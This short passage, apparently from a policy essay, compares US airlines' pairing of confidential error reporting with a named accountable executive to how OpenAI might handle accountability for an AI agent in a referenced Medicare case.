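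US airlines combine confidential reporting with individual accountability. Each must designate an accountable executive who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety. A pilot can report a mistake in confidence because the airline has already named someone else to answer for its safety. OpenAI could likewise protect the engineers who worked on the agent in the Medicare case and still publish which executive decides when to notify a government.
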